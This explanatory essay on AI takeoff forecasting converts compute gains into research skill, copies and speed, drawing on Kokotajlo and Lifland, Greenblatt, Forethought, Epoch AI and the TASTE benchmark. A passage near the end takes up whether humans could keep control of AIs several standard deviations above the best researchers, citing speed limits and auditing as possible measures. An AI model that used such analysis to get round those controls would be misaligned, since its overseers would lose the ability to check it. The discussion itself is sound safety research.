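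Kokotajlo and Lifland get 24x by another route, starting from the survey in which five researchers estimated that 30 fast AI copies of each employee would make overall progress 5x as fast. The agreement between the two calculations is limited evidence, because both use the same 2.5x for skill. A third method, which multiplies estimates of many separate improvements, gives 417x. They reject this as too high, although they had used the same approach to get the 5x for a superhuman coder. They have some reason to distrust it, because when the five researchers estimated separate improvements, their answers multiplied to about 14x, nearly three times the 5x they gave when asked directly about overall progress.

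Above the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the forecast depends on the survey of eight. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two median-to-best gaps above the best human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each gap multiplies research speed by 3.25, so two gaps multiply it by about 10, and the speedup rises from 25x for a SAR to about 250x for a SIAR. They use 3.25x instead of 6.25x because engineering would probably no longer be the bottleneck. With 6.25x, a SIAR would make research nearly 1,000 times as fast.

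They estimate that the distance from SIAR to ASI is 1.25 times the distance from SAR to SIAR. At the same rate, this would raise the multiplier by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, to more than 4,000x. They expect returns to diminish, so they lower the factor to 8, which gives 2,000x. This rough guess is the only explicit reduction in the multipliers for diminishing returns to skill above the best human.

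These numbers strongly affect how long an explosion takes. The forecast assumes the multiplier grows exponentially during each step. Applying that assumption to the median human-only times of 19 and 95 years gives the first row below, which matches the published medians for each step. The other rows keep the 25x and reduce only the value of skill above the best researcher.

| Value of the extra skill | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
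|---|---|---|---|
| 10x, then 8x, as forecast | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 3.2x, then 2.8x (half as much on a logarithmic scale) | 5.4 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| None | 9 months | 3.8 years | 4.6 years |

Even if better taste added nothing above SAR, fast and numerous automated researchers would still do 114 years' worth of human research in under five years. But the extra skill would shorten the climb from several years to several months.

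The newer AI Futures Model uses a smooth curve instead of separate multipliers. In it, a researcher d SDs above the median has 3.7^(d/3.1) times the median's taste, so the value of skill grows exponentially with SDs. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* rounds 3.1 to 3 and calculates that someone 9 SDs above the median would have about 50 times the median's taste (3.7^(9/3)). The commenter has "no idea" whether such a person could find research ideas that much better.

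This is about a 14-fold gain over the best researcher, who already has 3.7 times the median's taste. It is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 10x for a SIAR, which is a similar distance above the median. This is as expected, since both estimates start with a median-to-best ratio between 3 and 4 and repeat it.

Greenblatt's six OOMs would leave an AI 6.7 SDs above the best AI researchers. On the same curve, its taste would be worth about 17 times theirs. It would be worth about 4.5 times theirs if the best researcher is only twice as good as the median, and more than 50 times if the best is 6.25 times as good. A roughly threefold disagreement about how today's best researcher compares with the median therefore becomes a tenfold disagreement about the value of the AI's taste.

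*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, also treats taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, so 17 times the taste would amount to 17 times as much useful output from experiments. AI capabilities wouldn't necessarily improve 17 times as fast, since new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

The curve can't rise forever, and the model's developers include a limit on taste that makes it grow more slowly than an exponential. They consider an exponential a good approximation only around the human range. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the best possible experiment selection is at least 1,000 times as good as that of the top humans. At about 1.5x per SD, an AI would reach that level roughly 16 SDs above the best researcher, so a limit there would hardly affect a system with a lead of 6 or 7 SDs. A limit of 5x would make most of that lead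 worthless. Their argument that the best researchers don't seem close to a limit is evidence against a very low one, but it doesn't support any particular number.

### Where extra skill stops helping

Some tasks have a best possible answer. If a delivery company's routes are already within 2% of the shortest possible length, no system can shorten them by more than 2%, however many SDs it is above the best planner. AI research would eventually face the same problem. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold. If algorithms were already almost as efficient as possible, that AI would make very little progress.

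Other work depends on waiting for experiments to finish. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Skill can improve learning and choice, but it doesn't make a chemical reaction or a training run finish sooner. The same limit applies to coding skill. Lifland told AXRP that in the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times as fast if taste and compute stay the same. A summary under the post about the model gives a 90% range of 2 to 201 times for that figure.

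Sceptics often put this as Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI can't speed that up, it seems the whole process can't go more than twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this ignores the value of each experiment. An AI that chose experiments worth three times as much would triple progress, even if it saved no time.

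The reply is right, but the gain from choosing better experiments is limited. Suppose a laboratory typically runs ten year-long trials, one after another, to find a treatment that works. A perfect researcher would pick the right trial first and finish in one year instead of ten. Further skill would help only if it led to a shorter trial or a better treatment. For experiment selection to improve a thousandfold, the experiments that top humans choose must be worth about a thousandth as much as the best available ones. That is easier to believe in AI research, where the number of things to try is enormous, than in a field with only a few plausible options.

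An AI may also need experiments to develop good taste. Another commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that taste is mostly rules of thumb that researchers learn from seeing what works. Reading every textbook gives a newcomer a good start, but the rules become less reliable as research gets less familiar, and longer thinking can only partly replace new observations. On this view, a large rise in effective compute wouldn't produce a matching rise in taste unless experiments kept pace. A smarter AI might learn more from each observation, though, and the commenter calls this one of the most important unknowns.

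Prediction also has limits. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the weather ten times as precisely would then extend a useful forecast by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement would add the same again. A more intelligent forecaster could use the measurements better but couldn't remove the errors already in them. AI researchers have a milder version of this problem when they try to predict whether a method that works in a small model will work in a large one.

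In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt says diminishing returns to skill might be fairly steep in some fields. In AI research, however, the best scientist at a company seems to be much better than the median at turning compute into progress. The returns look heavy-tailed, meaning a few people at the top achieve far more than the rest. If greater skill still makes a large difference at the top of the human range, the natural guess is that it won't suddenly stop doing so just above it.

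But Greenblatt admits that returns could fall sharply just beyond the best humans, even if nothing within the human range suggests it. A lead of 6 SDs is larger than the distance from the median to the best in a field of 2 million people, so the forecast extends the pattern over a greater distance than the data cover. Greenblatt adds that we probably won't have good measurements of the variation among humans either. These are serious concessions because the speed-ups of 250x and 2,000x depend on that extrapolation.

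An AI blocked by a limit in one field might still achieve its aims by another route. If biological trials were too slow, for example, it might work on better simulations. Greenblatt considers 20 million copies of an AI working at 200 times human speed, with skill about 6 SDs above the human range. He gives a 50% chance that within a year they could achieve technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build things atom by atom. He says this estimate could change greatly, and it depends on the number of copies and their speed as well as their skill, so it doesn't show what 6 SDs would be worth alone.

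### Uneven abilities in 2026

Recent results show that describing AI capability with a single level of skill can be misleading. According to Pachocki, one of OpenAI's models has started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But even the best model in an August 2026 test was worse than human researchers at judging proposals for AI safety research.

The usual explanation is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, but the amount of compute each check takes may matter just as much. A proof checker can test many attempts using little compute. A computer can also measure whether a new training method works, but only by doing a separate run for each method. In mathematics, an AI can make up for mediocre judgement by making thousands of attempts, but this is much harder when every attempt uses scarce compute.

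Models' abilities are uneven even within research taste. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, is the test in which Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. It measures how often a model prefers the same AI safety proposal as experienced researchers, across 92 pairs. No other model scored higher, but other researchers would agree with the experienced researchers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents and Opus 5 had matched human experts in the preliminary test of taste with verifiable answers. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but nearly all of them did poorly.

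Part of the gap may come from a correctable bias. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

But the test couldn't show how far a model had surpassed the researchers, because the correct answers are their preferences. A model with better judgement would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. Such cases may be common. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and the test raises agreement to 77% by keeping only the pairs on which they were confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. In fields without independent evidence of who was right, people may be unable to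 tell an AI 2 SDs above the best human from one with unusual opinions.

Fields differ in at least two ways that a single number can't capture: how skilled the AI is, and how much a given lead over the best humans is worth. On the AI Futures Model's curve, an AI 6 SDs above the best researcher would make experiments about 13 times as valuable. The same lead would save the delivery company at most 2% and would not help anyone predict a fair lottery.

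Kokotajlo and Lifland face this problem at the other extreme. In AI 2027, the progress multiplier reaches one million by 2035, but in some fields AI might make discoveries that unaided humans never would, which would make the multiplier infinite. They suggest treating the million as a loose average of fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast and fields where the multiplier is much higher or infinite. An ordinary average that includes an infinite value is itself infinite, so a forecaster would do better to give the 1,000x for the fields where it applies and name the discoveries expected in the others.

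## A complete conversion for three sizes of explosion

Applying all the exchange rates to the same forecast shows roughly how much the result depends on each. The example below uses gains of 1, 6 and 11 OOMs. It is only an illustration, because it assumes every rate stays constant over ranges that nobody has observed.

One OOM is close to the limit that Erdil and Barnett expect in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Their argument relies on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett conclude that if AI researchers could replace computing experiments only that easily, an explosion would end before efficiency had risen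 tenfold. They know of no good estimate for AI research itself, and they don't rule out a value of 1 or more.

The three sizes measure different things. The first is the total gain before progress stalls. The second, 6 OOMs, is Greenblatt's median for the gain in the first year after full automation. The third, 11 OOMs, is the middle of Forethought's range for how far software could improve before reaching its limits, and an explosion might never get that far. In Forethought's median case, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that maximum, so progress stops accelerating after about 1.8 OOMs.

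Other forecasts fall in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention a 2023 model by Davidson in which an explosion, if it happened, typically brought 2 to 3 OOMs. They also mention GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI. By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times (4 OOMs) its level when the model came out, a limit Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low.

### The three results

Every column in the table starts with the AI from the Redwood Research essay, which runs as 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed and is half an SD below the best AI researchers. The low rate of 0.8 SDs per OOM is the bottom of the range derived from language models' exam results, 1.2 is Greenblatt's own rate, and 4 is the top of his range for AlphaGo Zero.

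| | 1 OOM | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of recent progress at 10x a year | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Years of recent progress at 15x a year | 0.9 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| Jumps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.5–2.1 |
| SDs added at 0.8 per OOM | 0.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| SDs added at 1.2 per OOM | 1.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| SDs added at 4 per OOM | 4 | 24 | 44 |
| Copies (3x per OOM) | 60,000 | 14.6 million | 3.5 billion |
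| Speed (1.25x per OOM) | 63x | 191x | 582x |
| SDs above the best AI researchers, at 1.2 per OOM | 0.7 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Nearest milestone, at 1.2 per OOM | SAR | SIAR | ASI |

The one-OOM explosion looks tiny partly because the table covers only what happens after full automation. The company starts with the labour of a million researchers, which is a much bigger change from today than the extra OOM. By the end it has 3.75 million, each slightly better than the best human. Someone who agrees with Erdil and Barnett about the explosion could still expect full automation to matter a great deal.

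With six OOMs, the AI passes the SIAR milestone, which is 6 SDs above the best researchers. Greenblatt points out that the AIs would be equivalent to about as many workers (copies multiplied by speed) as there are people alive, and would be much better than the best humans, so they would vastly outcompete humanity at cognitive work.

The SD rate could also affect whether people stay in control. Greenblatt thinks fairly ordinary methods probably couldn't control AIs like these. But he thinks AIs only 4 SDs above the human range might just be controllable, given strict limits on their speed and numbers and extensive human auditing. Outside AI research, where the AI starts 1 SD below the best people, six OOMs would put it 3.8 SDs above them at the low rate and 6.2 at the central one. We can't tell from exam results which of those rates is right.

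Whether 11 OOMs is enough for ASI depends on how one converts the definition of ASI into SDs. Kokotajlo and Lifland's distances put ASI 15 SDs above the best AI researchers, so the AI falls 2.3 SDs short. In a typical research field, ASI needs a lead of 10 SDs over the best human, and the AI leads by 12.2. Most of the difference comes from the extra distance Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for extending the AI's skill to every cognitive task. An AI could pass the threshold in most sciences and still miss it in its weakest subjects.

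The other SD rates give very different results. Six OOMs at 4 SDs per OOM would take the AI far beyond ASI, while 11 OOMs at 0.8 SDs per OOM would leave it only a little above SIAR.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the six-OOM case at 1.2 SDs per OOM, in which the AI finishes 6.7 SDs above the best AI researchers. Each row changes one assumption and holds the rest fixed.

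| Assumption | New value | What it changes | SDs above the best AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the explosion | 1 or 11 OOMs | Number of OOMs | 0.7 or 12.7 |
| Frontier gain for each OOM of catch-up gain | 0.5 or 2 OOMs | Number of OOMs | 3.1 or 13.9 |
| Rate of software progress with fixed hardware | Half the past rate | How fast OOMs arrive | 3.1 after one year |
| SDs per OOM, all evidence | 0.8 or 4 | What each OOM buys | 4.3 or 23.5 |
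| SDs per OOM, without games, brains or IQ questions | 0.8 or 1.35 | What each OOM buys | 4.3 or 7.6 |
| Scale of skill | Ranks instead of SDs | What each OOM buys | 2.4 |
| Use of the extra copies | Longer thinking instead | What each OOM buys | 9.7 |
| Starting skill | A company's average researcher | Where the climb starts | 4.2 |

The SD rate has the widest range, but nearly all of the width comes from AlphaGo Zero. Someone who expects AI to keep improving roughly as language models have can use the narrower range, and then the result varies by only 3.3 SDs. The number of OOMs matters much more in that case. Going from 1 to 11 changes the result by 12 SDs, and the uncertainty about catch-up gains changes it by almost 11. The second of these probably deserves more attention than it gets, since nobody has measured the correction for current language models. (It applies only if the forecaster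 worked out the six OOMs from catch-up rates.)

The assumed annual growth in effective compute has little effect on the AI's final skill. If a forecast is in OOMs, assuming 10x or 15x growth a year changes only how many years of progress it equals. If the forecast is five normal years of progress, the AI ends up 5.5 SDs above the best researchers at 10x and 6.6 SDs above them at 15x.

Moderate errors in the same direction add up quickly. Suppose a sceptic halves the six OOMs because catch-up gains overstate gains at the frontier, halves them again because hardware is fixed, and uses a rate of 0.8 SDs per OOM. The AI would then finish the year only 0.7 SDs above the best researchers, the same as in the one-OOM explosion at the central rate. The sceptic should check that the two halvings don't rely on the same evidence, because both draw partly on comparisons of old and new methods at different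 scales.

### Corrections to the number, pace and value of OOMs

The number of OOMs depends on the correction for catch-up gains, any allowance for discoveries that earlier AI systems have already made, and the estimate of the limits of software. The capability gained per OOM depends on the SD rate, the choice between ranks and SDs, and the division among skill, speed and copies. Switching to a different reference method changes both in opposite directions, so a forecaster has to adjust them together.

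Corrections for fixed hardware, retraining and limited compute for experiments mainly change how fast the OOMs arrive. They reduce a forecast with a deadline, such as Greenblatt's six OOMs in a year. They don't reduce Forethought's 11 OOMs, which is an amount of progress with no deadline, but software would take longer to achieve it and might never do so.

Compute for experiments could matter more than anything in the table. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' version of the argument, using a standard formula for combining labour and compute. If the two start out equally important and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can multiply the pace of progress by at most

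2^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, for values below 1. Forethought's example has an elasticity of about 0.83, which gives a maximum of roughly 30 times the current pace. The manufacturing figure of 0.7 gives only 5 times.

If software normally adds half an OOM a year, those limits allow about 15 OOMs and 2.5 OOMs in a year, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. Six OOMs in a year would need at least 12 times the normal pace, and therefore an elasticity of at least 0.78. Under these assumptions, the small difference between 0.7 and 0.78 determines whether Greenblatt's median is possible. Even if software normally added a full OOM a year, an elasticity of 0.7 would allow only about five OOMs in a year. Forethought's main simulation uses an elasticity of exactly 1, which imposes no such limit.

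### Checking someone else's conversion

Suppose someone claims that automated research will go ten times as fast for a year, producing ten years of progress, or ten OOMs, so AI will gain 12 SDs of skill and the company will have 59,000 times as many copies. The arithmetic is right at Greenblatt's rates, but a reader should ask several questions before accepting the result.

1. **What is the unit?** Research at ten times its normal speed produces ten years of software progress. If software supplies half of all progress, that is five overall years, or five OOMs at tenfold growth a year. The gain in skill falls to 6 SDs, and the number of copies grows 243-fold.

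2. **Which years are the baseline?** Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. If the older pace was one OOM a year, five years at the newer pace could be worth 10 to 15 OOMs. The claim needs to give the dates of its "normal" years, and say whether AI was already speeding up research during them. Suppose here that the baseline is 2020–2024, so the gain stays at five OOMs.

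3. **Does the gain measure up or down?** If the growth rate comes from the falling cost of matching old models, five OOMs of catch-up might mean 2.5 or 10 at the frontier. Some figures don't need this correction. Forethought's 11 OOMs, for example, already refer to greater capability at a fixed amount of training compute.

4. **Is hardware fixed?** Past software progress came while training runs were growing. If the rate halves without that growth, five OOMs become 2.5, and the AI gains 3 SDs. (Forethought's r already includes this reduction.)

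5. **Does the same gain pay for both copies and skill?** At Greenblatt's rates, 2.5 OOMs bring 3 SDs and about 16 times as many copies. The claim should say what kind of software progress it assumes, because if the savings come only from smaller models, the 3 SDs leave nothing for extra copies.

6. **How far is the result from the data?** The original 12 SDs are more than twice the distance from the median to the best person in a field of 2 million. The corrected 3 SDs are about the distance from a company's median researcher to its best few, but an AI that starts near the top would gain almost all of them above any human. The number of OOMs needs the same check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which supply much of the evidence for the SD rate, were only 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart, so even 2.5 OOMs goes beyond that comparison, and ten OOMs is at least six times as far.
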